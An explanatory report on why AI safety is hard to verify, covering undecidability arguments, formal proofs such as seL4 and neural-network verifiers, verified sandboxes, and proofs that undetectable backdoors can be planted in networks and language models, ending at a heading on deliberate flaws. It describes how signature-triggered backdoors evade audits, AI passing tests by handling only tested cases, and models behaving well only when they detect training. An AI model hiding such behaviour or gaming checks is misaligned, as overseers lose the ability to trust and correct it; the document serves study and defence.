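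A proof can sometimes cover a whole range of inputs without trying each one. But Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that there is probably no fast method that always works. Checking even one fixed, finite system is PSPACE-hard in the worst case, meaning it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. He compares it to chess, which is finite and has a correct answer for every position, but is far too large to work through. This result concerns the hardest specifications, and he accepts that others may be easier.

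Melo and colleagues propose to avoid the search by running the judge while the network is in use and replacing any output the judge rejects with a harmless dummy. This works for any model that always halts, but someone still has to write the judge, which means defining harm in a form that a computer can evaluate. The method also covers only one output at a time. An agent calls its model repeatedly in a loop that may never end, which can make the question undecidable again. Stopping the loop after a fixed number of steps makes it decidable, but Melo and colleagues note that this doesn't make the agent safe.

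### The wider case against control

All of this assumes that the program stays the same, but an advanced AI might rewrite itself. Gumbau Mezquita uses Rice's theorem to prove that, if rewriting can make a safe system unsafe, no program can decide in general whether a safe system will stay safe after its next change. He also argues that a second AI can't solve the problem by supervising the first, because any supervisor able to follow everything the first AI does would be just as hard to certify.

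Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. This goes beyond what he proves. For example, a program could print 1 today and rewrite itself every night to print the next number up. Its behaviour would never stop changing, but it is easy to prove that it would never print a negative number. He accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system restricted to a small, fixed set of changes, though such a system would give up some of its capacity to improve. He also calls it an empirical question whether any particular system will go wrong.

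*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) uses theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways. Even when some of a program's behaviour is undecidable, though, it can still be possible to prove that the program never takes a particular action.

Yampolskiy argues more broadly that advanced AI can't be fully controlled. He says computer scientists normally make sure a problem is solvable before they invest in it, but he knows of no proof or rigorous argument that people can control a superintelligence. He concentrates on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, because a method that worked there should also work in easier cases. He accepts that people can fully verify a program that only plays tic-tac-toe, and that they can make AI safer.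 But he argues that they can't make it 100% safe, and he considers anything less inadequate when human survival is at stake.

By that standard, even a very rare missed danger is unacceptable. But a checker that errs only by rejecting safe systems would meet the standard, as would a sound proof that one particular system is safe. Undecidability alone therefore doesn't establish his conclusion. The lack of a proof that control is possible also doesn't show that it is impossible. His practical point is harder to answer, because nobody has a checker that could reject every dangerous superintelligence and still approve a useful one.

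The theorems rule out an automatic test that takes any program, including any AI system, and always correctly determines whether it is harmless. Anyone who wants a guarantee has to limit what the system can reach or have it built in a form that permits a proof, and some harmless systems will be rejected.

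## What formal verification can guarantee, for software and for AI

No program can check every other program for harm, but formal verification can prove that one program meets its specification, a precise statement of what it should do. For the payroll program with the hidden date, the specification might be that every employee receives her full salary on every payday. A proof of this must cover every date, so it has to include both branches of the program. The proof fails on the branch for 14 March 2031, where an employee receives only 99% of her salary, and this failure exposes the rule that 1,300 tests missed.

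A weaker specification would have allowed the rule. Suppose the accountant had required only that the money leaving the firm's account each payday equal the total of all salaries. The program meets this specification because the missing 1% also leaves the firm's account, going to account X. The proof would be correct even though the staff would still lose their money.

### The seL4 kernel

The standard example of a proof about real software is the one for seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel that does as little as possible and leaves the rest of the operating system to separate programs. It consists of about 8,700 lines of C and several hundred lines of assembly code. Researchers wrote a specification of the kernel and proved that the C code meets it, using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

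They also proved two properties that matter for containment. Integrity means that a component running on the kernel can't change data without permission. Confidentiality means that information doesn't flow to a component without authorisation. Both hold whatever the component does, so nobody has to predict its behaviour. For some types of processor, a further proof shows that the machine code matches the C, so users don't have to trust the compiler.

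*A Survey of Security Research for Operating Systems* (2026) puts the total work on seL4 at about 22 person-years. *Fast, Secure, Adaptable* (2025), a paper on LionsOS, an operating system that runs on seL4, gives 12 person-years and $350 per line of code, or about $3 million. The two estimates probably count different parts of the project. According to seL4's *Fact Sheet*, the proofs are now 1.3 million lines long, about 150 for every line of C.

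*A survey on formal specification and verification of separation kernels* (2015) reports that the seL4 team found 160 bugs in the C code, 16 by testing and 144 while verifying it. The seL4 project says nobody has found a violation of a verified property since it completed the original proof in 2009.

Larger systems are much harder to verify because the effort grows with the square of the specification's length. LionsOS therefore consists of small modules with simple specifications and relies on seL4 to keep them apart. If ten modules each had a tenth of the full specification, proving them separately would take about a tenth of the effort of proving the whole system at once.

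### A valid proof with a false assumption

Every such proof has a trusted base, which is everything the proof doesn't establish but that must be right for its conclusion to hold on a real machine. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes this base in unusual detail. The proofs' conclusions hold only if the assembly code is correct, about 1,200 lines of start-up code have left the kernel in a proper initial state, the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proof assistant must also be right, although it has a small core and a separate program can check its results.

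The confidentiality proof also assumes that the hardware model includes every channel through which information can flow. The developers acknowledge that this is false. Their proof covers the storage channels inside the kernel but not timing channels, in which one program learns something from how long an operation takes.

Meltdown and Spectre, two groups of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, showed how much this can matter. To save time, modern processors start some work before they know whether they will need it, and discard the results if they don't. The discarded work could still affect how long later operations took. On many widely used processors, a program could use these timing differences to work out data belonging to another program or to the kernel.

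The confidentiality proof shows that if information flows only through the channels in the model, none of it flows without authorisation. Meltdown and Spectre used channels outside the model, so the theorem remained true, but users of the affected processors could no longer rely on it as evidence that their secrets were safe. The project can still correctly report that nobody has violated a verified property. The integrity proof doesn't rely on the assumption about channels, and the flaws let programs read data they shouldn't but not change it.

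### Proving something about a neural network

Programmers can write a specification for seL4 because they know what each of its operations should do. Nobody knows what each weight in a neural network should do, so researchers mostly specify how the network's outputs should relate to its inputs. The property they most commonly specify is robustness, which means the network's decision stays the same for every input within a given distance of a particular example.

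Consider a tiny network in a vehicle that reads two sensors, *x₁* and *x₂*, and brakes if its score is above zero:

*h₁* = max(0, 2*x₁* − *x₂*)

*h₂* = max(0, *x₁* + *x₂* − 1)

score = *h₁* − *h₂*

When the sensors read 1 and 0.5, *h₁* is 1.5 and *h₂* is 0.5, so the score is 1 and the vehicle brakes. If each sensor can be wrong by up to 0.1, *x₁* lies between 0.9 and 1.1, and *x₂* between 0.4 and 0.6. The lowest possible *h₁* combines the smallest *x₁* with the largest *x₂*, which gives 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2. The highest is 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8. In the same way, *h₂* lies between 0.3 and 0.7. The score can't be lower than 1.2 − 0.7 = 0.5, which proves that the vehicle brakes for every reading in this range. Test drives couldn't prove this, because the range contains infinitely many readings.

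The method becomes less precise over wider ranges. If the sensors can be wrong by 0.3, the same calculation puts *h₁* between 0.6 and 2.4 and *h₂* between 0 and 1.1, so the lowest score appears to be −0.5. But *h₁* is lowest when *x₁* is 0.7 and *h₂* is highest when *x₁* is 1.3, and a sensor can't give both readings at once. The true minimum is 0.1, so the vehicle always brakes. A verifier can prove this by cutting the range of *x₁* into eight equal slices and repeating the calculation on each. Ten inputs cut into eight slices each would produce about a billion combinations to check. Practical tools use tighter bounds and choose carefully where to cut, but they can still fail on large networks.

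### How far the tools have got

Researchers compare these tools in an annual competition. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182.

The largest network in the competition classifies images and has 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers, including its weights). Only 18 of the problems involved it, and some of those allowed just one pixel to change. The competition also included two vision transformers, which use the same general design as current language models. They had about 70,000 parameters each, because the people who proposed them had made them shallow and narrow enough to verify. Other problems concerned small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding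 collisions or help control power systems.

Leading AI companies mostly keep the sizes of their models secret, but Kimi K2, a language model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. It has roughly 7,000 times as many parameters as the largest network in the competition and 14 million times as many as the vision transformers in the competition.

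The properties differ even more than the sizes. A verifier can check that an image classifier still recognises a lorry when each pixel changes slightly, because the range of images is easy to define, but no similar range contains every request for help with a crime. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier with only black-box access may have to try every possible text up to a given length, so proofs about language models need some structure in the inputs. One group of competition problems involved sentences, but a language model had already turned them into lists of 30 numbers, and the tools verified only a small classifier that took those lists as input.

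*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to verifying a language model. It tests a method for checking whether GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, would still predict the same next word after a very small change to the numbers representing its input. At a radius of 0.002, the method gave a positive answer for 54% of the samples with one safety margin, but some of its answers were wrong. A larger margin removed every error the researchers could find and reduced the figure to 40%. Choosing a margin because no errors turn up in a sample is a form of testing, not a proof. Replacing one word with another would also probably change the input by much more than 0.002.

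Verifiers can contain bugs. NeuralSAT, the tool that came fourth in the main track, gave 94 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. Users can easily check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they must trust the tool when it reports that a property holds. Ladner and colleagues want tools eventually to produce proofs that other software can check, as seL4's developers already do.

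### The programme for provable safety

Some researchers want to go well beyond robustness and guarantee what an AI does in the world. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued for this in *Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI* (2023). Their examples included DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens, and AI hardware that provably works only in a permitted place or for a limited time.

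Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) generalised the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, dividing it into three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The result must be quantitative, but it can be an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee.

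For example, suppose an AI controls the pump that fills a water tank 300 cm deep. In the world model, the pump raises the level by at most 2 cm a minute and nothing else adds water. The specification is that the tank never overflows. Every ten minutes, a small program reads the level and lets the AI run the pump until the next reading only if the level is below 275 cm. The verifier can then prove that the water never reaches 295 cm, whatever commands the AI sends.

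If a plumber later fits a stronger pump that adds 3 cm a minute, the water can reach almost 305 cm and overflow. The proof is still valid, but the world model no longer describes the tank. The designers could have allowed for this by assuming a rate of 3 cm a minute from the start and lowering the limit to 270 cm. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this kind of caution where it is feasible. They also say that the model doesn't have to be complete, only detailed enough for the specification and the setting. For the tank, the model would need to allow for a change of pump.

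### The critics and the replies

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that the programme can't deliver strong guarantees against the most serious dangers in the near future. He says this is because proofs are about symbols and the world is not a system of symbols. Engineers used formal verification to show that software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021 was free of certain internal faults, but they didn't prove that the rover would land safely or that the computer's parts would keep working. He cites an analysis of Mars missions in which software accounted for only about a fifth of the risk of failure.

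He also doubts that anyone can model the harms people worry about most. He thinks that to prove a new virus harmless, a verifier would need to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Misinformation may be even harder to model, because nobody can write a formula for harm that depends on context and audience. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, and a chatbot's developers can't know who will eventually read its answer.

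One reader replied under Dickson's essay that he had attacked a more ambitious proposal than the one actually made, which was to stop a synthesiser from making certain pathogens. The specification for that can be a list of forbidden sequences. This answers the objection well for the pathogens on the list, but not for a dangerous sequence that nobody has thought to include. Defenders also reply, much as CSER did to Alfonseca et al., that engineers can design systems to be provable. That helps with the system itself but less with its surroundings. A programmer might prove that her own software never crashes, yet she would struggle even to specify that it will never trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's server.

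Dickson also argues that a customer who receives a proof that a chatbot is safe can't tell whether it describes the chatbot she is using over the internet. The programme's supporters accept that this is a problem. One of them, Ammann, directs a programme on provable safety at ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research. She writes in *Safeguarded AI* that people who didn't produce a proof need good reason to believe it is about the system in question. To address errors in the world model, supporters propose monitoring a system in use and raising an alarm when observations stop matching the model. In the tank, such a monitor could detect that the water was rising too fast.

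ARIA has since changed its plans. In early 2024, the programme aimed to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through a verified "gatekeeper". In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on this had become less likely. By then the programme had moved £18 million from training specialised AI systems to tools for modelling and proof, and it now prioritises cybersecurity. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) suggests a formally verified firewall for critical infrastructure as a demonstration.

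Ammann attributes the changes to rapid progress in AI and the poorer prospects for agreement, not to the critics' arguments. But the changes bring the programme closer to work the critics support. Dickson wants engineers to keep verifying code. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, favours using AI to write verified software, but says this can't replace other work on AI safety.

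### Proving the model safe or proving the box sound

Much of this disagreement disappears when the proof is about the box instead of the model inside it. The specification for a box can state that a program in one component can't write to another component's memory, without mentioning harm, and seL4's developers have already proved something very like this. A verified model is much further off. To prove that a language model will never help anyone commit a crime, researchers would need a definition of helping with a crime and a way to verify networks thousands of times larger than those in the competition.

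But seL4 is not a complete sandbox for an AI. The kernel leaves network software, file storage and most device drivers to other programs, which can have bugs. Most large models run on graphics processors, which normally have direct access to memory, so the drivers for these processors must be verified before seL4's proofs apply. This is less of a problem where the model stays outside the sandbox and only its commands run inside, since most commands don't need a graphics processor. A verified sandbox also can't screen what leaves it by a permitted route, such as an e-mail the agent is allowed to send.

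### Proofs written by AI

Cost has been the main obstacle to verified boxes, and AI systems may now be reducing it. They are suited to writing proofs because a proof assistant checks every step, no matter who wrote it. An AI can pass tests by handling only the tested cases, but a proof has to cover every case.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how two researchers directed AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. They gave the agents 6,058 prompts, and the agents worked for 2,153 hours, or about 21 minutes per prompt. The AI subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not including some rented computers. Many prompts just told an agent to finish a particular proof, but in the longer ones the researchers decided which abstractions to use or rejected an agent's suggestion.

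That is about a thousandth of the estimate for seL4. The comparison favours the agents, because their cost leaves out the researchers' time and the seL4 team had to develop methods that others could later learn from. But even if the researchers' time had cost a hundred times as much as the subscriptions, the total would have been about a tenth of the seL4 estimate.

Web browsers contain an engine that runs untrusted JavaScript code from web pages, and a bug in the engine can let a page reach things it shouldn't. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a small JavaScript engine verified down to its machine code. One researcher guided agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which wrote the engine, the tests and the proofs in four weeks. The engine itself took less than two hours, and nearly all the time went on verifying and extending it.

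In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) describes his own project. He reports that in five weeks he directed agents to produce a verified chain of components, from application software to the design of a processor, and that no human reviewed the proofs. He reserves human attention for design decisions and for the statements the agents have to prove.

AI has also helped build tools that verify neural networks. Over two months, Claude did most of the work on Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition, narrowly behind a tool built on years of research.

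These projects suggest that writing proofs has become much cheaper, at least for small systems and skilled researchers, but people still have to decide what to prove. In *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (2026), AI agents turned two written mathematical proofs into machine-checked ones for about $140 each. Human reviewers mainly checked whether the theorems and definitions matched the originals, and they had to give more feedback on the one whose original an AI had written. An agent that writes both the specification and the proof could choose a specification as weak as the payroll accountant's, and the proof assistant would accept it. Ammann therefore expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them.

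ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme is now funding teams to use AI to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs, in eight-week cycles. If they succeed, verified components could become affordable for ordinary sandboxes. But cheaper proofs won't make the hardware more reliable. An AI-written confidentiality proof would have been no better than a human-written one at protecting against the hardware flaws disclosed in 2018.

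## Proofs that a neural network can hide a backdoor

A bank that buys a neural network to screen loan applications can't fully specify how it should behave, because nobody can state the rule for a good borrower. The bank can only test the finished network on past applications. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest supplier could plant a backdoor that no practical amount of testing would find. For some simple kinds of network, inspecting the weights wouldn't help either.

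These proofs, unlike those based on the halting problem, concern auditors with limited time and assume that certain mathematical problems take far too long to solve. Nobody has proved these assumptions, but everyday encryption depends on similar ones.

### The bank and its supplier

The client chooses a training method. The supplier is supposed to follow it, but may secretly use a different method that produces both a network and a backdoor key. Anyone with the key can slightly change an application that the bank would refuse and get it approved. The supplier could sell this as a service to people with poor credit.

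Suppose an auditor receives either an honestly trained network or a backdoored one, with equal probability, and has to say which it is. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient method lets her do noticeably better than guessing. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the network's size. The definition has a black-box version and a white-box version. In the white-box version, she gets both the weights and the training data.

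A network with an undetectable backdoor must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, since otherwise anyone could tell them apart by counting mistakes. A good score on the bank's test data is therefore no evidence against such a backdoor.

### A trigger that nobody can guess

Trial and error fails even against quite simple triggers. Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the word-pieces that make up its input, and misbehaves when it reads one particular sequence of three. There are 100,000³ = 10^15 such sequences, so trying them all at a million tests a second would take about 32 years. A thousand times as many computers would reduce this to 12 days, but a trigger three tokens longer would multiply the work by 10^15.

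An auditor who can read the network might find the trigger without trial and error if it is stored there like a password in a program. Goldwasser and colleagues prevent this with a digital signature, which is how a phone checks that a software update comes from the manufacturer. The manufacturer signs the update with a secret key, and the phone checks the signature with a public key. The public key doesn't help anyone produce a signature, so someone who takes the phone apart still can't forge an update.

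A valid signature in the input triggers the network's backdoor. Ordinary inputs don't contain one, so the network behaves normally on them. To trigger the backdoor, the auditor would have to forge a signature, and an almost correct guess gives her no hint that she is close. At a common level of security, a forgery takes about 2^128 attempts, or about 10^25 years at a million attempts a second.

This black-box result applies to any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Even someone who has seen many doctored applications can't use them to doctor a new one.

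An auditor who can inspect the network's internals still can't find a single input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor. But she may notice that it checks signatures, which a loan classifier has no reason to do. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide this check. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes a backdoor for language models with the same limitation. Someone with full access to the weights may be able to detect it, but even they can't trigger it without the key using realistic computing power. An auditor could therefore know that a model contains something suspicious and never learn what it does.

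### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

The white-box result covers a much narrower class of models, those with a first layer of random numbers that training doesn't change, followed by a single trained layer. The supplier can train the model with the agreed method and data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The altered numbers look like ordinary random ones, but they contain a faint pattern that anyone with the key can exploit.

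Detecting the pattern is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers rely on the same problems for encryption that should withstand quantum computers. A second version, for a slightly different kind of network, assumes that finding a weak signal in noisy data is hard when the signal affects only a few of the many variables.

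*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes that the 2022 proof works only for a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution. That distribution defines what a clean network looks like. Language models have many layers, and developers train all of them. Nobody can say in advance how ordinary training will distribute a clean network's weights, so it is harder even to state what the backdoored weights have to resemble.

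The white-box backdoor is undetectable, but it is also of limited use to a criminal because it gives the supplier no power that other people lack. Anyone who sees one application before and after the change can make the same change to any other application. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026), an outsider without the key can fool the lattice-based version at least as effectively as someone who has it.

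Bogdanov and his co-authors prove a stronger result for networks with many layers. The first layer must again consist of fixed random numbers and must compress the input. The later layers can learn, as long as they don't stretch or shrink differences between inputs too much. With the key, someone can take any input and find a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. Without the key, no efficient method can find such a pair, again assuming that lattice problems are hard.

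Even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't reliably detect this backdoor. She could find the matching pairs by searching for long enough, but honestly trained networks of this type contain them too. The supplier is dangerous because it knows where to find them, and inspecting the weights can't reveal what the supplier knows.

The guarantee is fairly loose, however. If the first layer compresses *n* numbers into *m*, the auditor's advantage over guessing can be as large as roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For 10,000 numbers compressed into 100, that is about 10%. Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest that a developer could use the key honestly, to prove that it trained a particular model.

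Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues prove the most general white-box result in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024). They show that if a supplier obfuscates a neural network after training, a version with a backdoor is indistinguishable from one without, and they extend the method to language models. Obfuscating a network means rewriting it so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand how it works. Honest suppliers might do this to protect trade secrets.

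They describe their constructions as purely theoretical, because the kind of obfuscation these require is still far too slow to use. A client can also defend itself by simply refusing obfuscated networks.

### A game between attacker and defender

An auditor who can't find a trigger in advance may still be able to recognise it when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility as a game. The attacker chooses an original function and a distribution of inputs. The trigger is then drawn at random from that distribution. The attacker must produce a backdoored function that gives a different answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a small fraction *ε* of inputs. The defender then receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with its trigger, and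 must say which.

Suppose the bank approves everyone who earns more than £30,000, and the attacker can change only that threshold. To refuse a randomly chosen applicant who earns £50,000, the attacker has to raise the threshold to at least £50,000, which also refuses everyone who earns between the two figures. The attacker can't make the change small because the rule is too simple to single her out.

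The VC dimension measures how flexible a class of functions is. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. For the income rule it is one, because no income limit can approve the poorer of two applicants and refuse the richer. Christiano and colleagues prove that a defender with unlimited computing power can win almost every time if and only if *ε* is far smaller than 1 divided by the VC dimension.

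The defender wins by relearning the function. The defender collects random examples of the suspect function's answers, learns a new function from them and checks whether it agrees with the suspect function on the input in question. After repeating this many times, the defender takes a majority vote. A rare backdoor is hard to find by searching for its trigger, but it also almost never shows up in the random examples, so most of the new functions lack it.

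For a network with a trillion parameters, the VC dimension is probably at least a trillion, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a trillion. A long trigger phrase might well be that rare, but the exact version of the strategy takes exponential time.

A defender with realistic computing power can still win for any class of functions that a computer can learn efficiently from examples. But if strong obfuscation is possible, the defender can't win for the class of all reasonably small circuits, because an attacker can scramble the circuit so thoroughly that the defender can't tell the trigger from any other input.

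Defence can also be much easier than learning. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about an input until it reaches an answer. If all inputs are equally likely, each question halves the number that remain, so an answer 40 questions deep applies to about one input in a trillion. In a tree with 1,000 possible answers, fewer than one random input in a billion gets that deep. A backdoor triggered by few enough inputs nearly always needs a deep branch, so the defender can flag any input that ends up in one, which takes no longer than running the tree once. Nobody has found an equally simple sign of a backdoor in large neural networks.

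### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) explains that a client might remove a backdoor that nobody can detect, just as people wash their hands without first checking for germs.

They start from an old method for correcting unreliable programs. Suppose a calculator gets 15% of sums wrong, scattered at random, and 37 + 45 is one of them. The user picks a random number *r* and has the calculator work out 37 + *r* and 45 − *r*, then add the two results. All three steps are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If she does this 300 times with different values of *r*, the majority answer is almost certainly correct, though she never learns which sums the calculator gets wrong.

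A similar method works for a neural network if the true answers lie close to a linear formula. To check a suspicious input, the client draws a random straight line through it, runs the network on two other points on the line and extrapolates linearly from those two answers to estimate the answer at the input. She repeats this and takes the median estimate. Because the points are random, the supplier couldn't spoil the answers at many of them without making the network noticeably less accurate, which the client can test.

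The basic version can magnify the network's errors. With 100 input variables, the guarantee holds only if the network's usual error is at most 1/2,000 of the error the client will accept. To be sure of an answer within £20, she would need a network that is usually right to within a penny. Goldwasser, Shafer and their co-authors improve on this when the noise in the data is harmless, and they give related methods for polynomials and for some rules that depend on only a few variables.

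All these methods require the true answers to have a known mathematical structure. *Backdoors in ML* (Alam and Saalmann, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, lists as an open question whether natural language has anything comparable. Nobody knows how to replace a request for legal advice with several random requests and then combine the replies to get the advice.

The 2022 paper considers randomised smoothing, a method that needs less structure. The client runs the network on many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and takes the most common answer. This can defeat a backdoor that depends on a small, precise change. But a supplier who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger change, or corrupt the network's answers for every input close to a chosen applicant's.

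A client could also train the network further to try to destroy the backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and their co-authors prove that a supplier can rewrite any network so that further training by the standard method doesn't change it. A client who tried to retrain such a network would notice that nothing happened, which would be a reason for suspicion. The paper leaves open how far its white-box backdoors would survive further training.

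### Planted and accidental behaviour in AI models

Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 results rule out an efficient test that would catch every backdoor in every network. Their conclusion that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible" is broader than what they prove. A particular backdoor may still be easy to find if whoever planted it used no cryptography.

Methods for detecting ordinary backdoors in language models have worked in some experiments. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports near-perfect separation of triggered inputs from normal ones, even for a backdoor designed to evade detectors based on a model's internal activity. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to imitate the suspect model on harmless text, then looks for inputs on which the two differ internally. This method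 resembles the relearning strategy in the game.

The theorems don't cover hidden behaviour that arises by accident, because they assume that someone chose a key and hid a mechanism behind it. Ordinary training rewards a model's outputs, and nothing about that favours a signature check. Christiano and colleagues study backdoors as an analogy for models that behave well only when they detect training. They consider it unlikely that ordinary training would produce their obfuscated circuits, and much more plausible that a trained model would be obfuscated in a looser sense, simply because people struggle to understand how it works.

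The defender's results don't fully apply to real models either. In the game, the trigger is random, while in a real model it would depend on the training data and the model's design. Relearning might also fail, because if training produced the behaviour once, training a fresh model in a similar way could produce it again.

A developer auditing its own model has a large advantage because it has access to the whole training process. In the game, even the obfuscated circuit becomes easy to defend if the defender has the original key the attacker built it from. Similarly, the training data and records might reveal a trigger that nobody could find from the weights.

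A client who buys a model could ask for some of the same assurance, in the form of a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran the agreed training method on the agreed data. The client would also have to control or verify the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those alone is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. Such proofs currently take far more computing than the training, and Alam and Saalmann point out that they don't help if someone has poisoned the data.

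The theorems matter most to an auditor who receives only the finished weights from a skilled and possibly hostile developer. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation may be in this position when it checks adversaries' AI systems for backdoors. It can look for known kinds of backdoor, but finding none wouldn't rule out one hidden with cryptography.

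## Functions concealed in ordinary software, and how they were found

People hid functions in software decades before anyone proved that a neural network could conceal a backdoor. They mostly relied on ordinary programming skill, and in the best-known cases somebody noticed the hidden function. Those cases give some idea of which checks fail against real concealment and what works when those checks fail.

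### Thompson's compiler

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into an executable, the machine code that a computer runs. Security reviewers usually read the source and assume that the executable does the same thing. Ken Thompson, who had helped create the Unix operating system, challenged this assumption in his Turing Award lecture.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes a compiler that Thompson had altered to put a backdoor into Unix's login program. When it compiled that program, it added a second password that opened any account. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this. But people built each new version of the compiler with the existing one, so Thompson made his compiler also detect its own source and put both changes into the new version. He could then restore the original source.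 Readers would find nothing wrong with it, and anyone who rebuilt both programs from it with the altered compiler would get the backdoor again.

Thompson had already tried this on colleagues at Bell Laboratories. Cox obtained the code from him and describes running it in *Running the “Reflections on Trusting Trust” Compiler* (2023). The code is 99 lines long, plus a 20-line script, and dates from no later than June 1975. According to Cox, Thompson got another group at the laboratory to copy the altered compiler, and the backdoor eventually reached that group's login program.

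A mistake in Thompson's code exposed the trojan he had hidden in a compiler. Thompson (2021), in *Thompson trojan put into practice*, recalls that the compiler grew by one byte each time the group rebuilt it, and that they experimented until it stopped reproducing the changes. He isn't sure they ever realised what was happening. Others in the same mailing-list discussion remember the group discovering more. McIlroy (2021) credits the group with finding the hidden code without looking for it. Linderman (2021) recalls that a colleague, possibly prompted by the extra byte, found a reference in the compiler to a routine that didn't appear in its source.

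Without this bug, the attack might have escaped notice, and the version that Cox ran doesn't have it. Attackers have also tampered with programmers' tools outside the laboratory. In 2015, a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming tools added malicious code to more than 4,000 iPhone apps, whose developers didn't know the copy was counterfeit. They could have read every line they had written without finding the malicious code.

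### Compiling everything twice

A user who distrusts one compiler can switch to another, but must then trust that one completely. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, showed how to use a second compiler only as a check on the first. He developed the method from a short suggestion that Henry Spencer posted in 1998.

Suppose a firm suspects a compiler, A. The makers publish A's source and say they built A by compiling that source with an earlier compiler, P, whose source they also publish. The firm chooses a trusted compiler, T, which other people wrote for the same language, and proceeds as follows.

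1. It repeats the makers' own build, using P to compile A's source, and checks that it gets A again. If it doesn't, the makers' records probably omit some setting or tool, and the later comparison can't work. A corrupted compiler can pass this step.
2. It uses T to compile P's source. The machine code of the result, called stage 1, will normally differ from P's, because T translates differently. But stage 1 should behave as P's source specifies.
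3. It uses stage 1 to compile A's source. The result is stage 2.
4. It compares stage 2 with A, bit by bit.

Stage 1 and a clean P are two translations of the same instructions, so they should produce the same output from the same input. If A contains only what its source describes, stage 2 will be identical to it. Anything extra in A will be missing from stage 2, so the two files will differ. When Cox ran Thompson's code, the clean compiler was 10,724 bytes and the altered one was 12,918. Someone who put the altered compiler through Wheeler's procedure would get the shorter file at step 4 and know that something was wrong.

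No program can decide in general whether two different executables always behave the same way, for much the same reason that no program can check all programs for harm. Wheeler avoids that problem by checking instead whether two files are identical, which is easy.

The method fails if T has the same hidden change and recognises P's source, because T would put the change into stage 1, which would put it into stage 2, and the files would match. T can be slow, have bugs or even contain a backdoor of its own, as long as none of this affects the comparison. The defender can also choose T after the attacker has finished, so the attacker would have to corrupt every compiler the defender might pick. P must also be deterministic, meaning it always produces the same output from the same input.

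Wheeler proved that the method works under its stated assumptions and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had corrupted for the purpose. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* describes what he believes was the first public use by anyone else, on a small compiler called GNU Mes. Its developers got identical files on three versions of Linux, using three versions of GCC. Wheeler thinks this adds only limited confidence, because the GCC versions are closely related and the systems share many components.

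A match shows that the executable corresponds to its source, but somebody still has to read the source, because a backdoor written there would pass the comparison.

### Deliberate flaws that look like mistakes

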